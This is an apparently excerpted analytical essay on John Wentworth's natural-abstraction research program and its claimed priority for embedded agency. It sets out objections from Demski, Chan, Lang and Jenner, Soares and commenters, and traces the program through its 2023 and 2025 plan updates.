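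Later work has made progress on these. The Telephone Theorem and natural latents both describe what a small map should keep if the questions are about distant things. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), one of his yearly accounts of his research, Wentworth writes that natural latents improve on his earlier models mainly because they don't need infinite systems, tolerate approximation, and work for any probabilistic model.

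But a commenter raised the problem of how much computation it takes to find a good map. In games with hidden information, such as poker, players can simplify the game before solving it, but finding a nearly optimal simplification typically takes at least as much computation as solving the whole game. The commenter suggested requiring that maps not take too much computation to construct, and Wentworth thought the research sounded relevant. The requirement matters most for embedded agents, because an agent too small to store the territory may also be too small to work out the best small map of it. The premise shows that such an agent must abstract, but not that it can find the abstractions that are best under the theory.

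### From ordinary maps to maps that contain themselves

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. When drivers react to a traffic map, the best map is randomized, as if the map were a player in a game. Wentworth asked what the map's "utility function" in that game is, and he wanted the answer to come from the theory of ordinary maps. If it did, someone who knew what makes an ordinary traffic map accurate would also know what to optimize in a map that drivers react to. He called this a major reason for treating abstraction as the key to embedded agency, and not the other way around.

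Demski objected that the standard of accuracy probably doesn't carry over unchanged to cases with self-reference. He had in mind problems like Greaves's case of Emily, who improves her total accuracy by denying what she sees. Performative prediction also supports his objection, because the stable model and the optimal model can differ once a model affects its data, and the case without self-reference gives no reason to prefer either.

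Demski also suspected that self-reference changes what kind of thing a belief is. Without self-reference, it is reasonable to treat statements as basically true or false and beliefs as probabilities that they are true. The sentence "This sentence is false" doesn't fit this scheme, and some logicians handle such sentences with other kinds of truth value. Reflective oracles keep probabilities, but Demski doubted that their randomness was the same as uncertainty. He thought the same problem might affect the definition of abstraction.

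Demski's remaining objection was about strategy. Ignoring self-reference allows many tempting simplifications, some of which the harder case would rule out. He thought it was possible to find the right definitions from ordinary maps alone, by paying close attention to what feels right or wrong, but he expected much more guidance from the self-referential case.

Wentworth agreed that the worry about beliefs identified the right problem, but was more confident that the answer would look like probability. He thought the field lacked an interpretation of probability that covers both ordinary uncertainty and the randomness of players in a game, without relying on endless repetition or treating agents with beliefs as basic. He conceded that such an interpretation might involve more than a match between map and territory. He expected the key to be throwing away information, and illustrated this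 with two dice.

Suppose an agent rolls a 3 and a 5, and wants to forget the sum but remember as much else as possible. Afterwards, its beliefs about the sum should be the same as before the roll. It can't just remember the difference between the dice, because a difference of 5 would reveal that the sum was 7. A commenter found a method. For each possible sum from 2 to 12, the agent picks a random pair of dice values that add up to it, and then replaces the pair for 8 with its actual roll. It stores all eleven pairs without marking the real one, and gives each pair the probability that its sum had before the roll, so (3, 5) gets 5/36.

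A roll of two dice has about 5.17 bits of entropy, and the sum accounts for 3.27 of them. The list stores the other 1.90 bits, the most any memory can store without revealing something about the sum. If the agent later learns that the sum was 8, it can read the exact roll off the list.

The agent has to randomize to achieve this. The sum is 2 only if both dice show 1, so a fixed rule would produce one particular memory for that sum. If the memory mustn't reveal the sum, every other roll would have to produce the same memory, and the agent would remember nothing.

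The dice example shows that an agent can need randomness because it discards information, even with no opponent and no self-reference. This is encouraging for Wentworth, but to answer Demski he would have to show that this is the same kind of randomness a forecaster needs when facing the official, which the example doesn't show. The agent in the example randomizes to avoid keeping a fact, whereas the forecaster randomizes because any definite forecast would make itself false.

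Demski himself provided some of the best evidence for the premise. *Logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, turned out to handle self-reference well once it had its other desired properties. The philosopher Hartry Field started from the sorites paradox, which is about when a heap of sand stops being a heap as someone removes the grains one by one, and ended up with a theory of self-referential truth. So people have reached self-reference by working on something else. However, Demski pointed out that logical induction meant leaving the Bayesian framework, and that Field's theory broke with classical logic and the usual picture of map and territory. Even if Wentworth's route works, it may require changes to the ordinary theory.

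### Decisions and copies

An agent that is deciding whether to drop an apple on a table has to ask what would happen if it did, even if it can read its own program and see that it won't. It gets the answer from its map, so the map must support questions about hypothetical actions. Wentworth derived three requirements for a theory of abstraction from this:

- The map and the territory are both causal models.
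- Hypothetical changes to the map correspond to hypothetical changes to the territory.
- The agent recognizes its own computations and actions in the territory and represents them in its map.

He considered these the minimum an agent needs to make a plan on its map that works when carried out in the territory. He thought the question of how an agent should treat its copies could wait for a later decision theory.

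Wentworth then tried to build some of that decision theory in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*. He imagined two running instances of the same program, which both know the setup and whose choices jointly determine the outcome. According to functional decision theory, each instance should act as if it were choosing for both. Wentworth tried to reach roughly this conclusion in another way. Calling running code an "agent" is an abstraction, because it keeps the fact that the output maximizes some goal and discards the loops and arithmetic. He counts an abstraction as valid if the discarded details of separate parts are independent once the summaries are known. Treating only one instance as the agent fails this test, because the other has the same code. The problem goes away if the two are treated together as one agent.

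Wentworth acknowledged "glaring" holes in this. The outcome depends on what the two programs do, not how they compute it, so it isn't clear why the shared details should matter to the agent. His best answer was that the agent shouldn't know its own behavior in advance, because knowing it would lead to self-refuting predictions. For an agent that doesn't know its own behavior, the shared code would be evidence that the two choices will match. He wasn't satisfied with this answer and called the situation "kind of embarrassing". Another hole is that two programs could evolve the same behavior with no shared code. On this point he deferred to Demski, who had argued that what matters is whether two agents' behavior is correlated for a reason.

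This attempt weakens the case for the order of work Wentworth proposed. He had hoped to get decisions from abstraction and leave self-reference for later, but self-reference came up as soon as he asked why the agent should care about the abstraction. The other half of the premise, that one can study abstraction without a theory of decisions, looks sound, and the theorems about natural latents are good evidence for it.

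But those theorems don't meet his causal requirements. A natural latent is defined for any probability distribution, and *The Plan − 2023 Version* counts not needing a graph as an improvement. Dropping the graph makes the theory more general, but a distribution alone doesn't determine what would happen if someone intervened. The most rigorous results are therefore about a simpler object than the one Wentworth said an embedded agent needs.

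A commenter on *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* objected that it would be hard, and perhaps impossible, to fit decision problems into a physics described entirely in the third person. Wentworth relates detailed descriptions of a system to simpler ones, and all of them describe it from outside. But a decision problem is addressed to someone, as when the $5 and $10 bills are on the table in front of "you". Wentworth replied that his aim had largely been to remove the first-person element, for instance by seeking an account of probability that doesn't depend on anyone's point of view.

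So the outside view in his work is deliberate. If he succeeded, the theory could describe every embedded modeler without adopting any modeler's point of view. But his own requirement that an agent recognize itself makes this difficult. A perfect outside description of a city could mark every cartographer in it, and a cartographer reading it might still not know which one she is. She could compare the descriptions with what she sees around her, but this fails if two cartographers have identical offices and views.

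### Finding the map-makers

An agent that improves its own map-making faces a further problem, because its goals are defined in terms of the old map. Suppose the cartographer wants to keep the old quarter quiet, but her better map divides the city into noise zones and has no old quarter. She has to translate the goal, and she may find that it never referred to anything definite. Wentworth called such problems "hard mode". He thought that kinds of self-improvement that don't involve abstraction, such as rewriting a program to run faster, were usually easier.

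An agent's parts can also have goals of their own, so a theory can't treat the agent as a closed box. Wentworth concluded from this that the theory must also be computable, and that there must be algorithms that detect map-makers in the territory. Such algorithms are also central to his hopes for AI alignment, since he wants to be able to point at a human and have a machine work out what that human values. He thought recognizing map-makers was probably the hardest part of recognizing agents.

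He tried a simple version of this on *E. coli*. He took equations biologists had fitted to how the bacterium seeks sugar and looked for a Naive Bayes model embedded in them. *The Plan − 2023 Version* reports that the equations for finding the model were linear and easy to test, but that the result was extremely unstable numerically because the definition left too much undetermined. That instability is what one would expect from the coin-counting machine of Virgo and colleagues, whose count can represent many different odds.

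Wentworth took the failure to mean that his definition lacked constraints. One possible constraint is that the variables in an agent's model should correspond to things in its surroundings, and explaining that correspondence is again a problem of abstraction. The failure therefore somewhat supports his claim that abstraction comes first. It also means his early attempt at the required algorithm didn't work. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can't take its place, because someone has to give it the variables.

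Wentworth has two better examples of problems that depend on abstraction. The first is finding an *embedded tiling agent*, something that reliably copies itself in its environment, as a bacterium does, in a simulation of physics. A researcher has to say what counts as a copy when no two bacteria match atom for atom, and he guessed that this was about 80 percent of the problem. The second is a person who has planted a tree and wants the tree itself to be healthy, rather than wanting to believe that it is. "The tree" is a latent variable in the person's model, so the wish makes sense only if something connects that variable to the world. These examples make the fourth premise plausible, but they don't show that a solution to abstraction would solve the other 20 percent of the tiling agent problem.

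### Whether abstraction has to come first

Demski also argued that one can't expect an agent with limited computing power to get any particular decision right, only to improve over time. He concluded that a theory of embedded agents should be about learning from the start. Wentworth instead wanted to start by understanding agents that make a single decision, and then study the processes that produce such agents. He didn't expect anyone to make significant progress in the opposite order.

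Demski answered that researchers had studied the static picture much more, so the easier discoveries were probably in the neglected one. But he didn't think Wentworth's choice was a mistake, and told him to continue if he was making progress. They disagreed partly about what to study next, and researchers can reasonably make different choices about that.

Chan, Lang and Jenner questioned whether researchers must work out abstraction first just because a theory of agents depends on it. Probability theory formally rests on measure theory, a general mathematical account of size, but people can do a lot of useful probability without it. Similarly, a complete theory of agents might rest on a theory of abstraction that researchers don't need at the start. They agreed that abstraction seemed important for defining things like values, but were unsure whether it was necessary or a good first step.

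Wentworth replied that he didn't expect this to be clear to outsiders yet. He thought people would see it after they had tried and failed to solve the problems of agency themselves and kept running into the need for a model of abstraction. His own experience, including the failed test on *E. coli*, is some evidence for his view. But researchers could also work on a recurring obstacle alongside the others, so the analogy with measure theory still weakens the inference that a model of abstraction must come first because it is needed.

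### From 2020 to 2025

The stated purpose of the *Abstraction 2020* sequence was to study embedded agency. By 2023, embedded agency was one of several reasons to study abstraction. *The Plan − 2023 Version* describes natural abstraction as a bottleneck on many routes to AI alignment, including reading the concepts inside a neural network, clearing up confusion about embedded agency, and finding better methods for philosophy. Wentworth hoped for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in a system under selection, such as a brain or a trained network, tend to match the natural abstractions in its environment.

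This theorem would go beyond the ones about Alice and Bob because it would cover modelers with a physical makeup and a history. Researchers could also use it to test claims about agents by looking inside trained networks to see what they represent as a thing or as a copy of a thing. But the theorem as Wentworth describes it still separates the system from its environment. His list of problems to tackle afterwards includes embedded tiling agents, but not maps that contain themselves or maps that refute their own predictions, which he had once called the biggest barrier to a theory of embedded world-models.

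*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) still calls natural abstraction a bottleneck to understanding embedded agency. Wentworth divides work on natural abstraction into two approaches. The territory-first approach looks for properties of physical systems, such as the chaos in a gas, that make certain summaries best for everyone. He stresses that this explanation "mostly does not talk about properties of a particular mind".

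The mind-first approach trains neural networks on data from the physical world and looks for regularities in how they store what they learn. This approach does study the modeler, but Wentworth mainly wants to look inside networks to find out which abstractions exist in the world outside them. The networks would be less useful for this purpose if their answers changed that world, a case he doesn't discuss.

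In the same update, he calls natural latents a major foothold and says one could reasonably argue that they are the only rigorous one so far. He lists what the next footholds on the territory side should explain:

- why so many high-level descriptions take the form of diagrams with boxes and wires;
- which ways of representing a summary are natural;
- what general rules govern high-level laws, such as the gas laws;
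- how to generate realistic fine detail from a summary.

Self-reference isn't on this list either. One commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update*, writing about how networks learn, mentioned in a footnote that a mind's own decisions may change the data it learns from, but treated this as a complication for the future.

More than five years after the sequence began, Wentworth is still working on ordinary maps. The second premise remains untested, because nobody can check whether the rules for self-referential maps follow from the theory of ordinary maps until that theory is more complete. Meanwhile, the program lacks the guidance that Demski expected from the harder case. The time taken doesn't refute Wentworth's argument, which set no deadline, although he had called the questions about ordinary maps the simple ones.

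### What the critics object to

Chan, Lang and Jenner mostly criticized the program for missing proofs, a lack of experiments and theorems about infinite limits. They also noted that the theorems measure information but don't account for how a mind stores it or how hard it is to extract. This gap bears on embedded modelers and matters for Wentworth's requirement that the theory be computable. Wentworth agreed completely and said it had become the main thing he was working on.

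They also showed that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles on a line are either both to the left of a marker or both to the right. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so the side is redundant. But one can also describe the particles by their center of mass and the distance vector between them. Only the center of mass reveals the side, so the side is not redundant in this description.

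Wentworth answered that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. For example, he said, a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space makes no sense, and an evolving agent's senses wouldn't normally deliver one. Chan, Lang and Jenner remained tentatively skeptical, because physicists find the center of mass a reasonable variable. Wentworth's point about the senses relies on an embedded modeler, since it justifies the theorems' starting variables by how a body takes in its surroundings, but the theorems themselves don't include that body.

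Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized one of Wentworth's theorems in a review because it works only with infinitely many variables. The theorem concerns the information that survives when someone repeatedly redraws one variable at a time at random, given the values of all the others. Wentworth later admitted that finite cases had turned out harder than he expected, but natural latents, which have finite error bounds, largely answer the objection. Soares also expected that any notion of natural abstraction loose enough to cover windows would allow a great many abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would heavily influence which ones it attends to.

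Other critics share this concern about differences between modelers. A reader of Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique wanted the program to use learning theory, which could show what minds can learn with a given amount of data and computing power. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* thought that love and humor may be natural concepts for humans but less so for AI systems. *Abstractions are not Natural* discusses dependence on the observer and covers much of the same ground as Soto's conversation with Wentworth on that topic.

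None of these critics focuses on the theory leaving the modeler out of the world it models. Demski and the commenter who objected to third-person descriptions come closest, and Demski encouraged Wentworth to carry on. The others judge the theory by its claim that different minds converge on the same concepts, and it seems natural to test that claim on minds that only observe the world. But feedback can also prevent convergence, as it did in the two towns where identical depositors reached opposite forecasts about their banks.
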